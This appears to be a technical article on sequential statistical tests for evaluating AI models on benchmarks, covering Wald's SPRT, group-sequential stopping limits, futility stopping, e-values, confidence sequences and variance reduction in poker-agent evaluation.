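The sequential test saves close to half the trials at 20% in every row, but the number it still needs varies greatly. With a benchmark of 1,000 items, either method can distinguish 20% from 25%, but neither method can reliably distinguish 20% from 22%, because the sequential test would usually run out of items before reaching a decision.

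The test still ends quickly for a model far from the region. If a model fails every trial, the narrowest test in the table stops after 117 trials, about a fortieth of the fixed length. The savings therefore depend on both the width of the gap and where models fall relative to it. The same is true of other sequential methods, because they all get the same evidence from each trial, and the SPRT already uses it most efficiently at p0 and p1.

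A wider gap, from 20% to 50%, cuts the average to 14 trials for a model that succeeds 20% of the time, but it also means accepting either verdict for a model that succeeds 45% of the time. The evaluator should choose the gap based on that risk, before looking at the testing budget.

*AgentAssay* (2026) applies the SPRT to regression testing, which checks whether a new version of an AI agent has become worse. Its example tests a 90% pass rate against 80%, with error rates of 5% for failing a good agent and 10% for passing a bad one. The fixed-sample test takes 109 trials. The paper reports that the SPRT takes about 52 on average if the agent is still at 90%, and 34, a saving of 69%, if it has fallen to 80%. Wald's formula gives about 54 in both cases, which agrees with the first average but not the second, so the saving is about half either way.

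*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) uses the same formula to calculate how much human text an ideal observer would need to tell which of two language models predicts it better. With error rates of 5%, the formula divides 2.65 by the difference in the models' loss, the average penalty per token for poor predictions. A gap of 0.01 therefore takes about 265 tokens, and a gap of 0.001 about 2,650. The length grows with the inverse of the gap rather than the inverse square, because the loss difference already measures the average evidence in each token. The paper concludes that models become harder to tell apart as their losses converge. Its calculation assumes the observer sees each model's exact probabilities, which carry far more information than a pass or a failure on a benchmark item.

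### Examinees and chess engines

The SPRT has long been used to measure ability, first in people. A licensing exam or classroom mastery test usually needs only a pass or fail result, so a computer can stop asking questions once that result is clear. Richard Ferguson built a computer-assisted test of this kind for a school programme in his 1969 doctoral work at the University of Pittsburgh.

An exam board that sets its pass mark at 70% might choose 65% and 75% as the two rates. With both error rates at 5%, a candidate at 65% or 75% would answer a little over 100 questions on average, against about 224 in a fixed exam. A candidate who got everything right would pass after 21 questions, and one who got everything wrong would fail after 9. The board in effect accepts either result for anyone between 65% and 75%, so a candidate at 74% could fail despite being above the pass mark.

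Questions differ in difficulty, so a candidate's chance of success varies from question to question. In 1983 Mark Reckase proposed defining the two limits on a scale of underlying ability and using item response theory, which models the chance of a correct answer from the candidate's ability and the question's difficulty. Correct answers to hard and easy questions then move the total by different amounts.

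Chess programmers face a problem closer to the testing of AI models, since they compare a modified program with the version it came from. Stockfish, an open-source chess engine, tests changes on a platform called Fishtest, where many computers play the two versions against each other to determine whether the change makes the engine stronger. Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics* describes a generalised SPRT for these tests. A plain SPRT needs the exact probability of every outcome under each hypothesis, but the share of drawn games is unknown. The generalised version replaces unknown quantities with the values that best fit the games so far. Its error guarantees are therefore approximate and become exact only as the chosen error rates approach zero. The developers have checked many of their formulas by simulation.

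Fishtest also scores games in pairs, with five possible outcomes from two losses to two wins. Scoring pairs accounts for the fact that two games from the same opening are related, since some openings favour one side. The Stockfish project reports that this saves substantial testing resources compared with counting wins, draws and losses one game at a time.

The limits in Fishtest are differences in Elo, the rating scale for chess strength. On an adjusted version of that scale, the expected length of a test depends only on the limits the developers choose. In the forum thread *sprt and margin of error*, a developer had used Stockfish's limits of −1.5 and +4.5 points to compare the engine Komodo searching eight half-moves ahead with the same engine searching seven. Ajedrecista and Linscott replied that those limits suit small improvements, and that someone expecting a gain of 60 or 70 points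 would pick others. Ajedrecista suggested −15 and +45.

On the ordinary Elo scale, the original limits are less than one percentage point apart in expected score. Telling them apart with 5% error rates would take about 18,000 games on average if no games were drawn and the true difference were at one of the limits. Limits ten times as far apart would take about 180 games.

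## How do interim looks borrowed from clinical trials work on AI benchmarks?

A group-sequential design checks the results at a small number of planned looks, with limits set so that all the looks together produce false alarms at the chosen rate. Clinical researchers developed these designs because they cannot reanalyse a trial after every patient. The data go to a committee of outside experts that typically meets once or twice a year, according to the University of Washington's lecture slides *Interim Monitoring* (2023). AI evaluators have reason to check only occasionally because their trials run in parallel.

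### Why batches suit AI evaluations

Wald's test of a 20% success rate against 40% takes about 31 trials on average when the model's true rate is 20%. If each trial is a 24-hour agent run and the evaluator waits for every result before starting the next, the test takes about a month. The fixed-sample test needs 54 trials but finishes in a day if the evaluator can run them all at once, so it is the better choice for someone who has enough machines and needs the answer by the next day. Running trials in batches of ten takes about four days and roughly 35 to 40 trials.

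Once a batch starts, the evaluator pays for every trial in it, even if the first few results would have settled the question. *EarlyEval*'s predictions can save part of that cost, but they need reference answers or records of other agents' runs.

It is also safer to wait for the whole batch to finish before looking at the results. If successful agents finish early while failing ones continue until they hit a token cap, the first results will overstate the success rate.

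### How the looks depend on each other

Limits for several looks have to allow for the overlap between them. If the evaluator plans N items and looks after n of them, the look has an information fraction of t = n/N. With large samples, the z-values at successive looks follow a joint normal distribution with three properties:

- each z has a variance of 1
- its average is θ√t, where θ is the average z at the planned end (zero if there is no real difference)
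- the correlation between looks at fractions s and t, with s the earlier, is √(s/t)

The test statistic at a halfway look has a correlation of 0.71 with the one at the final look. For looks after 10 and 10,000 items, the correlation is only 0.03, so they behave almost like independent tests. Checking both at the 5% level gives a false-alarm rate of nearly 9.75%, compared with about 8% for two evenly spaced looks. The test statistics have the same joint distribution across looks whether they compare a score with a threshold, compare two models or measure many other things, so one set of limits works for all of them.

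A statistician chooses the shape of the limits. Software then takes a fraction of a second to raise them until the chance of crossing at least one, when there is no real difference, falls to the allowed rate.

### Pocock's limits and O'Brien and Fleming's

In 1977 Stuart Pocock proposed using the same limit for z at every look. For five evenly spaced looks and a two-sided false-alarm rate of 5%, that limit is 2.413, compared with 1.96 for a single look. In 1979 Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed limits that start very high and fall inversely with the square root of the look's number. For the same five looks and false-alarm rate, they are 4.562, 3.226, 2.634, 2.281 and 2.040.

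Suppose two models answer the same 1,000 items in five batches, and on one item in five exactly one of them passes. Only those items separate the models. One model's lead is the number of those items it passed minus the number the other passed, and z is the lead divided by the square root of the number of such items so far.

| Items so far | Pocock: limit for z | Pocock: lead needed | O'Brien-Fleming: limit for z | O'Brien-Fleming: lead needed |
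|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2.413 | 16 | 4.562 | 29 |
| 400 | 2.413 | 22 | 3.226 | 29 |
| 600 | 2.413 | 27 | 2.634 | 29 |
| 800 | 2.413 | 31 | 2.281 | 29 |
| 1,000 | 2.413 | 35 | 2.040 | 29 |

O'Brien and Fleming's falling limits amount to stopping at any look where one model is 29 items ahead. A single test after all 1,000 items would require a lead of 28, so the four extra looks raise the required lead by one item. Pocock's design allows stopping after the first batch with a lead of 16 but requires a lead of 35 at the end.

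An older, simple design by Haybittle and Peto requires z to reach 3 at every interim look and 1.96 at the last. Under this design, a model can miss the limit at an interim look, lose ground, and still win. In this example, a model with a lead of 35 after 800 items would not have won, because the limit there is 38. If its lead then shrank to 28 over the last 200 items, the evaluator would declare it better. According to the University of Washington slides, O'Brien and Fleming's limits fall as steeply as possible without letting a model win this way.

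The slides also show how each shape affects sample size in a comparison of two groups with four looks and a 90% chance of detecting the planned difference. The maximum sizes below come from the slides, and the averages follow from the corresponding limits.

| Design | Maximum per group | Average if the difference is as planned | Average if there is no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One look at the end | 165 | 165 | 165 |
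| O'Brien-Fleming type | 168 | 128 | 167 |
| Pocock type | 195 | 115 | 191 |

Pocock's limits suit evaluations in which large differences are common and the benchmark has more items than it needs, such as discarding poor checkpoints during training. O'Brien and Fleming's limits are the better default for a close comparison or a small benchmark, because a test that runs to its end loses almost no power. They also protect against acting on a faulty first batch. The slides give this as a reason for high early limits in medicine, where staff may not yet understand the protocol, and a new evaluation harness has similar early problems. According to SAS's *The SEQDESIGN Procedure*, Pocock himself did not advocate using his limits to stop early and declare a difference, since the weaker evidence they require might not persuade anyone.

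### When the looks do not go to plan

Both designs assume a set number of evenly spaced looks. Real evaluations drift from this when containers crash or a batch comes back short. In 1983 Gordon Lan and David DeMets replaced the list of limits with a spending function, which states how much of the allowed false-alarm rate the evaluator may have used by each information fraction t. For a one-sided rate of alpha, the two common choices are:

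- O'Brien-Fleming type: 2 × [1 − Φ(z<sub>α/2</sub> / √t)], where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z<sub>α/2</sub> is 2.241 if alpha is 2.5%
- Pocock type: α × ln(1 + (e − 1)t)

Halfway through, the first has spent 6% of its allowance and the second 62%.

At each look, the evaluator calculates t, the fraction of the planned data collected so far, finds the total false-positive allowance up to that point, and sets the limit to use exactly the part that earlier looks have not used. The University of Washington slides give the example of a trial planned to end at 200 deaths, with looks after 58, 110 and 200. The first two did not have to be chosen in advance. The O'Brien-Fleming type of function allows a cumulative 0.003%, 0.25% and 2.5% at these looks, which gives limits of 4.00, 2.81 and 1.97.

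The timing of the looks must not depend on the results. An evaluator may look on Friday because a batch finished that day, but scheduling an extra look because z was just short of the limit breaks the guarantee.

A larger change of plan, such as adding items after seeing the interim results, needs a different method, the conditional rejection principle, which Brannath and Fischer (2026) describe in *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs*. The evaluator calculates the probability, given the results so far, that the original plan would end in a false alarm if there were no real difference. Any new plan for the remaining data is acceptable if its false-alarm rate is no higher than that probability. In the O'Brien-Fleming example, if one model leads by 20 after 600 items but the models are actually equal, the original plan still has about a 19% chance of declaring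 that model better. The evaluator could therefore drop the plan, run 2,000 new items, and test those alone for the same model's superiority at the 19% level, while keeping the overall false-alarm rate at 5%.

### Futility stopping

In the cost table, neither sequential design saves much when there is no difference to find. *Multiple Hypothesis Tests Controlling Generalized Error Rates for Sequential Data* (2014) points out that both original designs stop early only to declare a difference. A comparison of equal models therefore nearly always runs to the end. Futility stopping adds a lower set of limits that ends the test when a positive finding has become unlikely. Stata, a statistics package, supports tests that stop for efficacy (a positive finding), for futility or for both.

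In the earlier decision with limits of 20% and 50%, the evaluator runs up to 30 trials in six batches of five. Stopping at any alarming count without correction gave a false-alarm rate of 7.8%. Pocock's limit for six looks, with a one-sided false-alarm rate of 5%, is z = 2.164, which corresponds to a p-value of 1.5%. Because the normal approximation is poor with so few trials, the evaluator compares exact binomial p-values with 1.5%. The result is then "reached" if the model passes at least 4 of 5 trials, 6 of 10, 8 of 15, 9 of 20, 11 of 25 or 12 of 30.

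Suppose the evaluator also stops for futility, reporting "not reached", if there is at most 1 pass after 10 trials, 3 after 15, 5 after 20 or 7 after 25. The figures below are calculated over every possible sequence of batch results.

| Design | False alarms (true rate 20%) | Missed capabilities (true rate 50%) | Average trials at 20% | Average trials at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One look after 30 trials, bar of 11 | 2.6% | 4.9% | 30 | 30 |
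| Pocock limits, no futility stopping | 2.4% | 8.3% | 30 | 16 |
| Pocock limits with futility stopping | 2.4% | 9.3% | 16 | 16 |

Futility stopping roughly halves the number of trials run on a harmless model and raises the rate of missed capabilities by one percentage point. The test with both kinds of stopping is weaker than the 30-trial test, so it is fairer to compare it with a smaller fixed test. Compared with a fixed test of 26 trials and a bar of 10, which has error rates of 2.3% and 8.4%, the saving is about 40% rather than half.

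These futility limits are non-binding, which means the evaluator calculated the upper limits as if futility stopping did not exist. The false-alarm guarantee therefore still holds if a team continues past a futility limit. Binding futility limits would allow slightly lower upper limits, but continuing past a futility limit would then raise the false-alarm rate.

The two sets of limits need not be equally strict. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested drugs for irregular heartbeat in the late 1980s. Its investigators proposed a one-sided test because they were confident the drugs could only help, but its monitoring board set a limit for harm as well. In April 1989, after 48 of an expected 300 deaths and cardiac arrests, z was −3.22, past the harm limit of −2.97, because patients on the drugs were dying more often. When the trial continued with a third drug, the board allowed an error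 rate of 5% for finding harm and 2.5% for finding benefit. An evaluator looking for a dangerous capability can similarly accept more false alarms and demand strong evidence before stopping early with a reassuring result.

### A test on 206 vision-language models

Arviv and colleagues, at IBM Research, applied a group-sequential design to saved results from the Open VLM Leaderboard, which scores models that take both images and text. They used 206 models and six datasets with about 14,400 examples in total, and scored each model by the plain average of its six dataset scores. Each evaluation began with 600 examples and added 100 at a time, with stopping limits from the Pocock spending function. A comparison that used the whole benchmark could have almost 140 looks. Most of these add very little, since two looks 100 examples apart near the end have a correlation above 0.99. The paper reports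 that frequent looks caused no problems as long as batches were a reasonable size.

Estimating a single model's score to within ±3 points took about 15% of the examples, ±2.5 points about 20%, ±2 points about 30%, and ±1.5 points about half. Even the full benchmark gives only about ±1.35 points, because the smaller, noisier datasets count as much as the large ones. Extra examples from a large dataset therefore do little to make the average more precise.

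The 80% saving is substantial, but it comes mostly from accepting a wider interval. The number of examples needed for a given precision varies much less between models than the number needed for a verdict, so an evaluator who fixed the sample at 20% in advance would have ended up with a similar interval for most models. The sequential rule helps by finding the right sample size without a guess and correcting the interval for the repeated looks.

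Comparing pairs of models is a better test of early stopping because the number of examples needed varies greatly from pair to pair. Arviv and colleagues compared 1,000 pairs drawn from the top 50 models and stopped each comparison once the difference was significant at 95% confidence. This usually saved at least 60% of the examples for pairs more than 2 points apart, but pairs less than 1.2 points apart typically used the whole benchmark without showing a significant difference. When the researchers also stopped comparisons once the gap was clearly within 2 points, many of these close pairs finished early too. This equivalence margin serves the same purpose as a futility limit but is more useful, because a gap within 2 points is itself a finding.

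Other experiments combined stopping rules:

- Ranking five models from the top 15, with a 2-point margin, took 60% of the examples.
- Checking whether a new model beat a baseline by at least 2 points took 63%.
- Dropping models that scored below 60 and measuring the rest to within 2 points took 30%, against 50% without the cut-off.

The last figure is puzzling, because a ±2-point interval cost about 30% in the single-model experiment, which had no cut-off. The paper does not explain the difference.

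### How far the results support the method

The paper reports that the sequential method separated 76% of the 1,000 pairs, while a fixed sample of 1,200 examples separated 55%. However, the sequential method could use up to 14,400 examples, twelve times as many. A fixed test on all 14,400 would have separated at least as many pairs as the sequential one, because it uses its whole error allowance on a single look. Arviv and colleagues note that the fixed-size method they used extracts more from each example, so most of the 21-point advantage comes from the larger maximum sample. The paper does not compare the sequential method with a fixed sample equal to its average sample size, which would be the informative comparison.

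A user can detect the fixed sample's failures by calculating the interval and checking whether it includes zero, which is how the paper counts them. The paper calls these failures invisible to the user, but that is true only of a user who reads just the two scores.

The lack of a correction for multiple comparisons is a more serious gap. Khosravi and Huo tested a Pocock design with ten looks, modelled on Arviv's, by using it to determine whether each of 20 simulated models belonged in the top three on a benchmark of 5,000 items. Without a correction, the design produced a false statement in 2.7% of runs and settled every model's status in 56%. With a correction for all 380 ordered pairs, it settled every model's status in only 3%. Their own method did so in 99% of runs, with about as much testing as the uncorrected design.

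Khosravi and Huo were comparing their own method with a rival, and part of their method's advantage comes from treating the benchmark as a finite set. Once 90% of the items have been scored, the remaining 10% can hardly change the ranking, whereas the z-test treats all the items as a sample from a larger population. The 2.7% error rate is also reassuringly low, probably because no two of the simulated models were exactly equal. Even so, a leaderboard that corrected Arviv's design in the simplest way would lose most of its savings.

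### Stopping for any reason

Arviv and colleagues list a pre-specified number of looks among the method's assumptions, then remark that a user can in principle stop for any reason and the statistical guarantees will hold.

An evaluator who stops at the third of five planned looks because the money ran out, or because a more interesting model arrived, does not raise the chance of a false alarm, since each look's limit already allows for all the others. The interval at that look is also valid. The only loss is a lower chance of detecting a real difference.

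The method no longer limits false alarms to the intended rate if the evaluator adds looks beyond those planned. Suppose five planned looks give no verdict, so the evaluator finds more items and runs five more batches at the same limit of 2.413. Ten looks require a limit of 2.555 to keep the false-alarm rate at 5%, so the rate rises to about 7%. Choosing when to look based on the results causes the same problem. Khosravi and Huo therefore classify the method as valid only at looks set beforehand.

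Other methods let the evaluator continue indefinitely, but they are less likely than group-sequential designs to detect a real difference when the schedule of looks is known in advance. Sokolova and Sokolov (2026), in *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials*, simulated a trial with 20 evenly spaced looks. A group-sequential design detected a real effect 86.1% of the time, and a test that remains valid at any stopping point detected it 72.3% of the time. When they monitored the results continuously, the second test detected the effect more often.

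## Can a test stay valid whenever it is stopped?

Some tests, called anytime-valid, hold their false-alarm rate whenever the evaluator stops, even if the stop was unplanned. They suit evaluations that end because the money ran out or the provider withdrew the model. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of how well vision-language models read price charts, lists both among the routine reasons for stopping early. Compared with a fixed-sample test of the same length, an anytime-valid test is less likely to detect a real capability and gives wider intervals around the estimates.

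### Betting against a hypothesis

The usual explanation is a betting game, set out in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022). A sceptic who doubts the null hypothesis starts with one unit of money and, before each trial, buys a ticket whose payout depends on the result. The sceptic can never go into debt, and the ticket price is fair if the null hypothesis is true, so in that case no strategy makes money on average. A sceptic who gets rich anyway either was very lucky or is right to doubt the hypothesis.

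Suppose the null hypothesis is that a model's success rate is at most 20%, and the sceptic suspects that it is 40%. For each unit staked, the ticket pays 2 after a pass and 0.75 after a failure. If the true rate is 20%, the average payout is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 1, equal to the stake. At any lower rate the sceptic loses money on average, and at 40% the average payout is 1.25.

The payouts of 2 and 0.75 are the likelihood ratios for a pass and a failure in the earlier example of Wald's test. If the sceptic reinvests everything after each trial, the sceptic's wealth therefore equals the likelihood ratio for all the results so far. That test ended after nine results, which give the following.

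| Trial | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | pass | fail | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| Wealth | 2 | 1.5 | 3 | 6 | 4.5 | 9 | 18 | 13.5 | 27 |

For a false-alarm rate of 5%, the evaluator declares "reached" once the wealth is at least 1/0.05, or 20, which happens at the ninth trial.

An e-value is the value of a quantity that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. The payout of a one-unit ticket is an e-value. An e-process is a running quantity, such as the sceptic's wealth, that is an e-value whenever the evaluator stops. In this example one game covers every success rate up to 20%, because the ticket's average payout is at most one unit at all of them. When a null hypothesis is too varied for one game to cover, Ramdas and colleagues have the sceptic play a separate game against each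 part of it and count only the lowest wealth.

### Why the evaluator can look as often as they like

The guarantee comes from an inequality that Jean Ville published in 1939. Suppose the null hypothesis is true, and the sceptic plans to quit on reaching 20 units or after N trials, whichever comes first. No ticket pays more on average than it costs, so no plan for quitting can raise the sceptic's average final wealth above the initial 1 unit. Let q be the chance of reaching 20. Games that reach 20 add at least 20q to the average, and the other games cannot lower it because wealth is never negative. So 20q is at most 1, and q is at most 5%. This holds for every N, so it also holds with no limit on the number of trials.

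The quitting plan is needed only for the proof. Whatever rule the evaluator follows, a false alarm requires the wealth to have reached 20 at some point, which happens in at most 5% of evaluations where the null hypothesis is true. With the usual significance test, an evaluator who can keep checking without limit is certain to get a false alarm eventually. The betting test avoids this because the sceptic's wealth tends to shrink when the null hypothesis is true. At a true rate of 20%, it typically falls to about 0.01 after 50 trials, which leaves little chance of ever reaching 20.

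*CELEUS* (2026) scores only some benchmark items and uses a cheaper model's predictions for the rest. It rejects a hypothesis at the same limit of 1/alpha. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* also uses this limit, and describes the result as valid even if testing stopped because "the budget ran out".

As Brannath and Fischer note, this test is Wald's without the lower limit, so it can end in "reached" but never in "not reached". To make both verdicts possible, the evaluator can add a second sceptic who bets against a success rate of 40% or higher. This sceptic's ticket pays 0.5 after a pass and 1.33 after a failure. Stopping when either sceptic has 20 units is the same as running Wald's test with stricter limits of ±ln 20, so each error rate is at most 5%.

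An evaluator may also base the verdict on an earlier point in the run. If the wealth rose to 27 at the ninth trial and three failures then reduced it to 11.4, the verdict of "reached" still stands at the 5% level. But the highest wealth in a run, picked out afterwards, is not an e-value. Hartog and Lei (2026), in *Family-wise Error Rate Control with E-values*, separate the two cases for this reason. An evaluator who wants to carry the evidence into another test must use the wealth at the moment of stopping.

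### Choosing the bet

Any fair bet keeps the false-alarm rate down, but a poor one makes wealth grow slowly. No other bet makes wealth grow faster over many trials than the likelihood ratio, provided the model's true rate is the one the sceptic suspected. If the sceptic suspects 40% but the true rate is 30%, wealth grows so slowly that reaching 20 units takes about 460 trials on average. A sceptic who suspected 30% would need about 110.

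Splitting the initial unit between the two guesses solves most of this problem. The combined wealth is at least half of what the better guess alone would have earned, so the sceptic reaches 20 by the time that guess would have reached 40. For a model at 30%, this takes no more than about 130 trials. A sceptic who spreads the money over every rate above 20% will eventually detect any model above 20%, however small the difference. *Distribution-uniform anytime-valid sequential inference and the Robbins-Siegmund distributions* (2023) notes that statisticians call such procedures "tests of power 1". Detection is certain only if testing can continue indefinitely, which no benchmark allows.

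The sceptic can also adjust the bet from trial to trial, as *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* does, as long as each bet depends only on earlier results.

### Intervals that hold at every sample size

A confidence sequence keeps an estimate's interval valid whenever the test is stopped. It gives one interval for each number of trials, and in a 95% sequence, the chance that all the intervals contain the true value is at least 95%. An ordinary 95% interval has that chance only at a single sample size chosen in advance.

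One way to build a confidence sequence is to have a separate sceptic bet against each possible success rate, starting with 1 unit. After each trial, the interval consists of the rates whose sceptics have not yet reached 20 units. The sceptic betting against the true rate reaches 20 units in at most 5% of evaluations, so the true rate stays in the interval throughout in at least 95% of evaluations.

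The table compares the two kinds of interval for a model that passes about half its trials. The confidence sequence uses the formula and default setting from *AV-AIVAT* (Li, Chen and Huang, 2026), a paper on evaluating poker agents. With that setting, the sequence is narrowest relative to an ordinary interval at somewhat over 1,000 trials.

| Trials | Ordinary 95% interval | 95% confidence sequence |
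|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±14 points | ±37 points |
| 200 | ±7 points | ±12 points |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 points | ±4.8 points |
| 10,000 | ±1.0 point | ±1.6 points |

The confidence sequence needs about 2,400 trials to be as narrow as the ordinary interval is at 1,000. The gap is much larger at 50 trials because the evaluator chose a setting that favours long runs. A different setting would narrow the early intervals and widen the late ones, but the evaluator has to choose the setting before seeing the data.

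### What the freedom to stop costs

Koning and van Meer (2025), in *Anytime Validity is Free*, compare how often two tests detect an effect in up to 100 normally distributed measurements, with a true mean 0.3 standard deviations above the null value. A single z-test at the end detects the effect 91% of the time. A likelihood-ratio test that can be stopped at any point detects it by the 100th measurement 79% of the time, even when the test is designed for exactly the right effect size. If the effect size has to be learned from the data along the way, the figure is 47%.

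The sequential test loses power because it reserves part of its error allowance for trials after the hundredth, which never take place. A sceptic who finishes with 15 units has also gathered a lot of evidence, but a yes-or-no verdict at the 5% level does not reflect it.

Koning and van Meer argue that this drawback is avoidable. Their method starts from an ordinary fixed-sample test and tracks the probability, under the null hypothesis, that the test will end in a positive verdict given the results so far. Like the sceptic's wealth, this probability stays the same on average after each new result if the null hypothesis is true. In the earlier 20-trial test, which requires 8 passes, it begins at the test's false-alarm rate of 3.2%. If the model passes 7 of the first 10 trials, it rises to 89%, the chance that a model with a 20% pass rate would pass at least one of the remaining 10. At trial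 20 it is either 0% or 100%, and the verdict is the same as the ordinary test's.

The claim is correct, but it helps less than an evaluator might hope. The probability usually reaches 1 only when the verdict can no longer change, so waiting for certainty usually saves no more trials than curtailment. An evaluator can stop a little sooner by accepting a slightly higher false-alarm rate. Gordon Lan and colleagues showed in 1982 that stopping once the probability passes some level, say 85%, gives a false-alarm rate of at most the original rate divided by that level, which here is at most 3.8% instead of 3.2%. This saves few trials, however, because it only stops tests that are nearly settled.

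The probability is more useful to an evaluator who has to change the plan. Koning and van Meer show that the evaluator can use it as the allowed false-alarm rate of a new test on new data, much as in the conditional rejection principle from clinical trials.

### The same tests in two vocabularies

Brannath and Fischer prove that adaptive designs, including those that rely on this principle, are formally equivalent to tests built on e-values, so an evaluator can rewrite either kind as the other.

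In the earlier O'Brien-Fleming example, one model's lead after 600 items gave the original plan a 19% chance of declaring it better even if the models were equal. The allowance for an error in that direction was 2.5%, so the first e-value is 0.19/0.025, or 7.6. The evaluator then tests the models on new items at the 19% level. The second e-value is 1/0.19, or about 5.3, if the test is positive and zero if not. The product of the two is therefore either 40, which equals 1/0.025, or zero.

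In the nine-trial run, the sceptic had 13.5 units after the model passed five of the first eight trials. Multiplying by the 5% allowance gives 67.5%, the highest false-alarm rate a follow-up test may have. The evaluator could therefore drop the original bet and declare "reached" if the model passes at least one of five new trials. A model with a 20% pass rate would do that 67.2% of the time, so the overall false-alarm rate stays within 5%.

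Brannath and Fischer see the difference between the two traditions as one of emphasis. Designers of clinical trials try to use up the whole error allowance, which is why every outcome in the first calculation ends at either 40 or zero. E-value tests usually leave some of it unused, and in return an unfinished result can still be built on. A wealth of 13.5 falls short at the 5% level, but another team can later multiply it by the e-value from its own new trials of the same hypothesis. Brannath and Fischer regard these aims as incompatible, since a test cannot use its whole allowance and also keep some for later. They also caution that the usual argument for the fastest-growing bet assumes a potentially unlimited number of stages, so it may be a poor guide when there are only a few.

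A group-sequential design is therefore the stronger choice if the evaluator knows when the looks will take place, as it was in the simulated trial with 20 looks. E-processes make sense if the end date is uncertain or if many models need separate stopping points. Khosravi and Huo use betting for leaderboards, where testing of each model can stop as soon as its status is clear. In their simulations, stopping models one at a time took 22% of the full amount of testing, compared with 84% for a rule that stopped them all at once. On real results for 20 leading models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, their method had certified half of the 190 pairwise orderings halfway through the benchmark.

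### A 74-fold saving at poker

Poker is a hard case for stopping rules because the result of any hand is mostly luck. Libratus, a poker program, played 120,000 hands against professionals over 20 days. The organisers had fixed that number beforehand, so they played every hand however clear the margin became. Li and colleagues put the cost of running a language-model agent at 7 to 30 cents a hand.

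Their method, AV-AIVAT, combines a confidence sequence with AIVAT, an existing technique for removing luck from the score. Suppose a card comes that is worth 6 big blinds (poker's standard unit of betting) to the agent, while the average over all the cards that could have come is 2. AIVAT subtracts the difference of 4 from the agent's result. It corrects for the agent's own random choices in the same way if their probabilities are known. These corrections average zero, so they don't change the expected score, even if the value function, which estimates what each card is worth, is poor. Better estimates remove more of the noise.

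Li and colleagues replayed 71,439 recorded hands from 15 configurations of language-model agents and found that the corrections cut the variance of the results by a median factor of 54. They also measured how many hands it took to estimate an agent's average winnings to within 1 big blind per hand. With an asymptotic confidence sequence, it took a median of 74 times as many hands without the corrections as with them. With an empirical Bernstein sequence, it took only about 1.4 times as many.

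The asymptotic sequence estimates the variance from the hands played so far, so it narrows as soon as the results become less noisy. The empirical Bernstein sequence is exact at every sample size, but it needs a declared limit on how much a single hand can win or lose, here 200 big blinds. The sceptics behind it must be able to cover their losses after the worst possible hand, so they can stake only a little on each one, and their wealth grows slowly even if the actual results barely vary. Li and colleagues show that the half-width of this sequence is always at least 4 × B × ln(2/alpha) / t, where B is the declared limit and t is the number of hands. At an alpha of 5%, an interval of ±1 big blind therefore takes at least 2,952 hands, no matter how much luck the corrections remove.

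The 1.4 figure is also only descriptive. No player can lose more than the 200 big blinds they start a hand with, so uncorrected results have a known limit, but nobody has proved that corrected results stay within it. Li and colleagues proved a limit for corrected results in Leduc hold'em, a toy game with six cards, by working through its entire game tree. The limit was 117 chips, although corrected results had a standard deviation of about 1.4 chips. After 4,000 hands the exact interval was still ±0.435 chips, within 1% of the narrowest possible.

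### What an asymptotic guarantee is worth after 57 hands

For a tighter target of ±0.5 big blinds, the asymptotic sequence stopped after a median of 56.5 corrected hands. "Asymptotic" means the interval becomes indistinguishable from an exact one as the number of hands grows without limit, so the theorem gives no error rate for a sample as small as 57 hands.

Li and colleagues therefore measured the error rate. They shifted each set of results so that its average was zero, drew new sequences from it, and counted how often the confidence sequence wrongly excluded zero. For corrected results, the average rate was 12.4%, against a nominal 5%. In a second simulation, which pooled all the hands and monitored each run for up to 5,000 hands, the rate was 10.4%. An ordinary interval, checked after every hand from the thirtieth, gave 61%. The asymptotic sequence is much more reliable than repeated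 checks of an ordinary interval, but its error rate is still roughly twice the nominal rate.

The likely cause is rare hands with very large results. By the formula for the sequence's width, an interval of ±0.5 big blinds after 57 hands implies that the results so far had a standard deviation of only about 0.75. The largest corrected result in the data was about 154 big blinds, and one such hand would move a 57-hand average by 2.7, more than five times the interval's half-width. Short runs usually contain no such hand, so they underestimate the variance. This probably also explains why the reduction in hands was larger than the 54-fold fall in variance, although the same formula predicts a reduction well below 54-fold. In Leduc, where results are much less extreme, the asymptotic sequence missed the true average in only 2.25% of 400 runs.

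The practical answer is to require more hands before the first look, which Li and colleagues allowed after 30. Even at 30 cents each, 500 hands cost $150, so an evaluator who has already cut the noise this much can afford to wait. The evaluator would need to run simulations beforehand to find how many hands bring the error rate down to 5%, since it was still above that in the paper's longer runs.

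Confidence sequences also let an outsider check someone else's early stop. In the simulation with the ordinary interval, 1,227 of 2,000 agents with no real advantage were falsely declared to have one, typically after 59 hands. Li and colleagues recalculated the asymptotic sequence from the same hands at the same stopping points, and it contradicted all but one of those claims. The outsider needs the corrected results up to the stopping point but doesn't need to know why the test stopped.

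### Corrections that produce any result

No stopping rule can protect a test from a flawed value function. Kim and Sandholm (2026) demonstrated this in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, using 10,000 published hands between the poker program Pluribus and 13 professionals. The original analysis of those hands shows how useful the corrections can be when researchers apply them properly. Pluribus lost by 0.07 big blinds a hand on the raw results, with a standard error of 0.088, but the AIVAT correction put it ahead by 0.048 and reduced the standard error to 0.025.

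Kim and Sandholm then tuned a value function on the same hands it was correcting. When they tuned it to minimize variance, all 14 players appeared to win about 2 big blinds a hand, roughly 20 times a win rate that poker players consider immense. This is impossible, because one player's winnings are another's losses. When they tuned it for statistical significance instead, they could show that every player had won and, with a different value function, that every player had lost. All of those p-values were below 10<sup>−60</sup>.

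AIVAT guarantees an unbiased score for any value function, but only if the function is chosen independently of the hands being scored. Tuning it on those hands is like placing a bet after seeing the result. Kim and Sandholm conclude that evaluators must fix the function before they see the data, and they know of no published use of AIVAT that broke this rule.

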